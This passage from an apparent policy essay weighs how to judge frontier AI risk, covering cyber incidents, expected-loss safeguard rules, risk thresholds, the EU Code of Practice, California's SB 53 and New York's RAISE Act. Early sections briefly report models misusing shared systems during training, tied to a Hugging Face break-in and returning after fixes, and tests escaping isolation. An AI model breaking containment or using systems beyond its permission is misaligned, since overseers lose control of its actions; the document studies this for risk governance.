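It was wrong even though the conditions should have favoured it. A developer testing its own model on its own computers owns the system and can inspect it. Someone who says that a pathway through the outside world is incomplete has neither advantage. Zero Energy is a milder example. The mistake that helped the models was in a network built by specialists, and a government agency had helped review the network's security design.

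Supporters of the pathway test can reply that these errors call for a better map of the pathways, not a different method. That is partly right, but closing one route doesn't show that there are no others. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had caught models misusing shared systems during training weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the behaviour returned within days.

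AISI responded as if its next judgement might also be wrong. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Live monitoring is the important addition because it can catch a route that nobody had identified in advance.

The incidents can't tell anyone how often isolation fails. That would require knowing how many tests stayed contained, and how many escapes nobody noticed.

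### How much harm has followed

For most of 2026, the effects one would expect from such rapid growth in capability were hard to find in real attacks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an effort costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That comparison makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but it also means more than one company had the capability.

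In September, software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true on 3 November, when Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC also told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). These forecasts came from people with access to secret intelligence, so they deserve some weight, but they are not evidence of harm.

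Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that one of the tools involved was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

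The NCSC's description of these attacks partly supports both sides of the argument. None of the weaknesses were new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. An assessor who looks only for newly completed pathways would find very little here. But the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, and the NCSC still called the result an uplift in capability. The tools had made existing pathways cheaper, much as Rodriguez and colleagues had expected.

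The harm AI has added is harder to measure. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could include many that the same people would otherwise have carried out by hand. Measuring the added harm would require knowing how total attacks and losses changed, and the NCSC's warning didn't include those figures. SaferAI's cyber models estimate the added harm, but they rely on expert judgement rather than counted incidents.

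Breaking in is only part of a crime, which may partly explain the delay. AISI's hardest range ended when the model gained control of the target, but a criminal still has to turn that access into money. That depends on whether victims will pay, whether there are buyers, and whether banks or police intervene. Suppose a gang can break into ten companies a month but can collect from only two. If AI raises the break-ins to 100, the gang may still collect from only two until it finds a way to handle more.

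This limit restricts criminals' income more than it protects their victims, since the other 98 companies still have to clean up. It also does not stop spies or saboteurs. According to the NCSC, AI will probably not change what hostile actors want, but it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)).

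Another limit is that AI-driven attacks are noisy, so defenders who are watching can spot them easily. The NCSC warns that this may change if people build stealthier tools.

Access to models limits attackers less than it used to. The NCSC partly blamed the autumn's attacks on cheap, capable open models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, a developer's safeguards on a hosted model will delay misuse of those capabilities by only months.

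### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders used the same skills on a large scale in 2026. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn, and Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. In a contest run by DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. CSIS notes that after the OpenAI break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

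Repairing a software flaw permanently removes it for everyone who installs the repair, and biology has no close equivalent. A model that is very good at finding flaws could in principle leave attackers with fewer of them. Counting a model's hacking ability only as a danger will therefore overstate the net risk. CSIS recommends that evaluators also ask whether a capability strengthens the defence.

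The difficulty is that a repair does nothing until somebody installs it. Suppose a company learns of 100 new flaws a month and repairs 16% of its backlog each month, the rate that Mell and Spring cited. The backlog settles where repairs match new arrivals:

backlog = new flaws per month / monthly repair rate = 100 / 0.16 = 625

If AI doubles the number of flaws that researchers find and the company keeps repairing them at the same rate, the backlog rises to 1,250. The company has to double its repair rate to 32% to get back to 625. Real repair teams don't work at a constant rate, and they try to fix the worst flaws first, but faster discovery still helps defenders only if repair speeds up too.

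Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more than defenders, at least in the short term. Attackers can run an AI agent on somebody else's network and accept a few failures. Defenders have to keep their own network running, and Chismon considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on. His reasoning is more about organisations than about models, so better models won't necessarily correct the imbalance. His view also conflicts with Kapoor and colleagues, who rated marginal cyber risk as low partly because they assumed the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

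### Why a cyber barrier can fall so quickly

CSIS gives two reasons why cyber threats have developed faster than biological ones. The whole operation takes place online, where models can work directly with code and networks. Developers also train models heavily on skills that are easy to check, such as programming, where a computer can test automatically whether the code runs. Laboratory results are harder to check, and biological work requires materials that a model can't supply.

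Digital steps are quicker to retry, which adds to the difference. If a step succeeds one time in ten, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). For a digital step that takes a day, an attacker can run 20 copies of a model at once and have the results the next day. One person repeating a two-week laboratory procedure would need 40 weeks for 20 attempts, and a failed attempt may not reveal what went wrong.

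The calculation overstates the attacker's chances for two reasons. The attempts aren't really independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail all 20 times. Failed attempts can also alert the victim. If defenders notice the attack and shut it out after three attempts, the chance of success is only 27%. Repeated attempts therefore don't overcome detection in the way they overcome other barriers. Detection is largely missing from the evidence on capability, because AISI's ranges have had nobody defending them. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

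Barriers that depend on skill have been much less durable. On Zero Energy, the barrier stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but stopped GPT-6 Astra in none of its completed runs. An assessor would have been right to clear the first model because it couldn't get through, but couldn't have cleared the second for the same reason. In biology, nobody has yet repeated the Active Site trial to see how such a barrier holds up against newer models.

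## Which decisions and laws call for which test

Whether a barrier will last matters more for some decisions than for others. A developer that runs an unnecessary test wastes a little money, but one that publishes a model's weights too early can't take them back. The three positions may be less opposed than they look, because their supporters often have different decisions in mind.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

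A simple rule connects probability to action. If a safeguard would prevent a harm, it is worth paying for when

p × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the harm would happen without the safeguard, *L* is the loss if it did, and *C* is the safeguard's cost, including any useful work it hinders. If the loss would be $100 billion and the safeguard costs $50 million, the safeguard is worth having at any probability above 1 in 2,000.

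A harm can pass this test while its pathway is still incomplete. Suppose one essential step is missing, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will supply it this year and a 10% chance that the harm will follow if they do. The probability of the harm this year is then 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is $100 million, twice the cost of the safeguard. The developer should pay for the safeguard, even though an assessor who reports that there is no complete pathway is right today and will probably still be right at the end of the year.

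The same rule weighs against expensive safeguards for very unlikely dangers. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is $100,000, so a developer that spent $50 million on prevention would be spending 500 times the expected loss. An expert-level test score doesn't change this unless it is a reason to think the probability is higher.

The rule also assumes that the safeguard works. If it would remove only a fifth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 400. If attackers could get the same help from another company's model, the safeguard might prevent almost nothing, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument.

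### How the answer changes with the decision

Cheap precautions make sense at much lower probabilities than expensive ones. The costs below are invented, and each precaution is assumed to prevent the same $100 billion loss.

| Decision | Cost | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Run extra tests | $100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Build a safeguard | $50 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Withhold the model | $5 billion | 1 in 20 |

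A danger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 justifies testing but neither of the other measures. Tests prevent nothing by themselves, so the first row also depends on a warning coming in time for somebody to act on it. The table shows why raw capability can be enough to justify monitoring, while a developer needs to know much more about the pathway before it withholds a model.

Publishing a model's weights lengthens the period over which a company has to assess the probability of harm. If the chance of the harm is 1 in 5,000 each year, a company that hosts its own model can reasonably put off the $50 million safeguard and reconsider next year. A company about to publish the weights can't add the safeguard later, and over ten years the probability is about 1 in 500. It should therefore pay for the safeguard now, or keep the weights private if no safeguard would survive publication.

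The rule may approve more safeguards than anyone has the money or staff to build, so developers also have to decide what to fix first. A developer might have $50 million and a choice of two safeguards that each cost that much. One would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. The other would prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Both are worth buying, but the first prevents twice the expected loss. The pathway test is most useful for this kind of ranking, as it is for network administrators, because lower-ranked dangers stay on the list.

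Liability comes up after the harm, when someone has already completed the pathway. The question is then how much the model contributed to the harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) borrow the "but-for test" from law as a minimum for attributing a harm to a model. Under this test, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. The test has the same gap as Meta's "uniquely enable", since in the two-company example it could clear whichever model the attacker used. Koessler and colleagues also think that the test alone would include too many cases where a model contributed only slightly. They suggest counting harms that stem directly from a model's development, deployment or use. This would include what malicious users do with the model, but not the losses of workers whom AI displaces.

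### When nobody knows the probability

To apply the rule, a developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. This matters because the exact figure is often unknown, especially for the gravest harms. If every credible estimate lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, experts who disagree by a factor of ten can still agree to build the $50 million safeguard.

The decision is harder when the estimates fall on both sides. If one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 100, their average is about 1 in 200, which favours the safeguard. But 99% of that average comes from the second expert, so the decision depends on whether that expert deserves equal weight. Similarly, somebody who imagines a loss of $100 trillion can justify the same safeguard at a probability of 1 in 2 million, which hardly anyone can tell from 1 in 200 million by judgement.

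Requiring people to describe a pathway makes sense even if they needn't show that it is complete, because an expert who has to say which steps produce a figure of 1 in 100 gives others specific steps to dispute. If a cheap test could narrow the range of estimates in time, it should come before the expensive safeguard.

A developer's own calculation can also go wrong because the developer pays for safeguards while other people would bear most of the loss. A developer that counted only its own losses would build too few safeguards, even if it knew every probability exactly.

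### Setting the risk first

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed starting with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

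Many industries use a pair of limits like this. When a risk falls between the limits, operators must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than the simple rule, because a company may have to buy a safeguard that costs somewhat more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to set the risk threshold, model the pathways from capabilities to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. In an invented case, a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe, and a risk model gives these estimates:

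| Score on a capability test | Added risk per year without safeguards |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 |

The risk passes the limit somewhere between scores of 60% and 80%, so a cautious developer would set its capability threshold at 60%. The developer can also use the risk estimate to work out how strong its safeguards must be, which it can't do from a capability score alone. A model that scores 80% needs safeguards that remove at least four-fifths of the risk. But the right threshold depends on the assumptions behind the estimate. If ten times as many people started trying to cause the harm, a score of 60% would mean a risk of about 1 in 2,000, even though the model hadn't changed.

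In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, since attackers might lack access to the model or society might strengthen its defences. The pathway camp makes the same complaint, but Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds when making decisions, rather than wait for complete pathways. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

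They were cautious because the estimates were so unreliable. Few incidents had happened, and the information was split between companies, which knew what their models could do, and governments, which knew more about possible attackers. A company that wanted to release a model would also have a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggested having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no single assessor controls the total.

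Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't settle what level of risk is acceptable for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit for AI.

A year later, experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave capability a smaller role. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports their view that risk managers should estimate probability and severity in numbers where they can, use a set of representative scenarios where the margin of error would be too large, and use capability alone only where scenarios are impossible too. Cybersecurity seemed the best candidate for numbers, because it has records of past incidents and because small AI-assisted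 attacks will probably come before large ones.

The order is sensible, but the harms with the worst possible outcomes are often the hardest to quantify. Caputo and colleagues say this about loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously. The last resort may therefore apply to some of the gravest dangers. For this kind of uncertainty, Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is worse or the risk is more severe. They also want companies to reassess released models when the threat changes, for example when a skilled new malicious group appears. Like Koessler and colleagues, they think governments and the public, rather than companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

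### What the European Code counts

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses all three approaches. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, cover only the most advanced models.

Signatories must develop scenarios for each serious risk and collect information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and forecasts. They then test the model and estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". To decide whether the risk is acceptable, they normally compare the model with tiers that must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" but may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any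 the model has reached.

A missing step can therefore lower the estimate under the Code, but it doesn't remove the capability from the assessment. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for safeguards that people get around. They must estimate when they will have a model that passes the next tier, which can give them time to build safeguards. If a risk isn't acceptable, they cannot proceed until they have dealt with it.

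The Code's introduction also applies the precautionary principle to risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. It calls for signatories to consider current trends in development and adoption when they identify risks. The principle affects which risks signatories identify, and a separate acceptability test governs what happens next.

The Code doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own. They must choose it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit just before a release, but a developer with a high tolerance for risk can still set a high limit in its framework.

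### What the American texts count

The US standards agency NIST has no binding test. Its AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse risk counts both the capability and the rest of the pathway. NIST's broader framework for managing AI risk recommends that companies define "risk tolerances" but doesn't give much guidance on how, as Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more specific. Its text, available in the online AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological,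 radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

A risk can be "foreseeable" even if some steps aren't possible today, and a model can "contribute" to it without supplying every step or being the only one that could. Both models in the two-company example could therefore qualify. But a test score isn't enough by itself, because the risk must be material and end in a stated amount of harm. The law doesn't define "material", so courts or regulators may have to decide how likely it must be that a missing step will become possible.

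The law addresses capability separately, by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for identifying models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". In effect, it defines the danger by its outcome and leaves developers to look for it by testing capability.

SB 53 also sets a baseline for the marginal risk from information a model provides. The information doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives them too, so new model releases don't widen the exception. The exception covers only information, not what a model does as an agent.

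Some large harms appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could cost far more than $1 billion without any single incident reaching that amount. A cyberattack that a criminal closely directs also doesn't fit the wording about human oversight. An assessor who looked only for catastrophic risks as defined in SB 53 could miss much of the everyday cybercrime that dominated the dollar estimates for Mythos Preview.

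New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same words as California's law. The bill text published by the New York State Senate begins its definition with "a foreseeable and material risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the definition continues with "materially contribute" and the same threshold of more than 50 people. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the limits on computing power and revenue that determine which developers the law covers also match California's. New York aligned its law with California's partly by weakening an earlier version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment cut the maximum penalties to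 a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and its "materially contribute" wording is part of a definition, not a rule about who must compensate victims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law doesn't require developers to mitigate the risk. It is true that the law sets no fixed standard for mitigation, but large developers must describe how they apply mitigations and then comply with their own frameworks. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring a clear promise, though a vague promise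 is much harder to break.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A California developer that announced "no complete pathway" without looking for one could violate this prohibition, although the law protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

### How companies' published risk models scored

These laws and the Code depend heavily on what companies write in their frameworks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

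Meta scored highest for risk modelling, or working out how a capability could lead to harm, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company had published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as what attackers can do, so they had said little or nothing about how they would notice if somebody supplied a missing step.

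The scores show how far companies' written frameworks were from the third position, but they don't measure safety. SaferAI didn't assess what companies did in practice, and it checked whether a framework described a process without judging how good the process was. The criteria came from a proposal by some of SaferAI's researchers, who based it on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the frameworks that SaferAI graded.

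### What outsiders can't check

A company with a detailed but private risk model could also have scored badly. It may be keeping the details private for security reasons, as Meta does. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Large developers also send summaries to the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and those summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

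In the EU, signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. According to CSET, developers have to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce that risk.

Confidential review could fill part of the gap. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government AI institutes keep the plans for sensitive uplift studies in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before the studies begin. Reviewers could then check whether a study could detect a dangerous effect, and the protocol would stay confidential.

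Some of the missing information would be safe to publish. A developer could give the range of its probability estimate and the date of its next review without describing any step. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the range was right, but they could see whether it had changed since the last model, and whether the safeguards had changed with it. When developers redact the parts that must stay secret, SB 53 requires them to explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. If something goes wrong in that time, investigators may be able to compare what the developer knew about the missing step with what it told the public.
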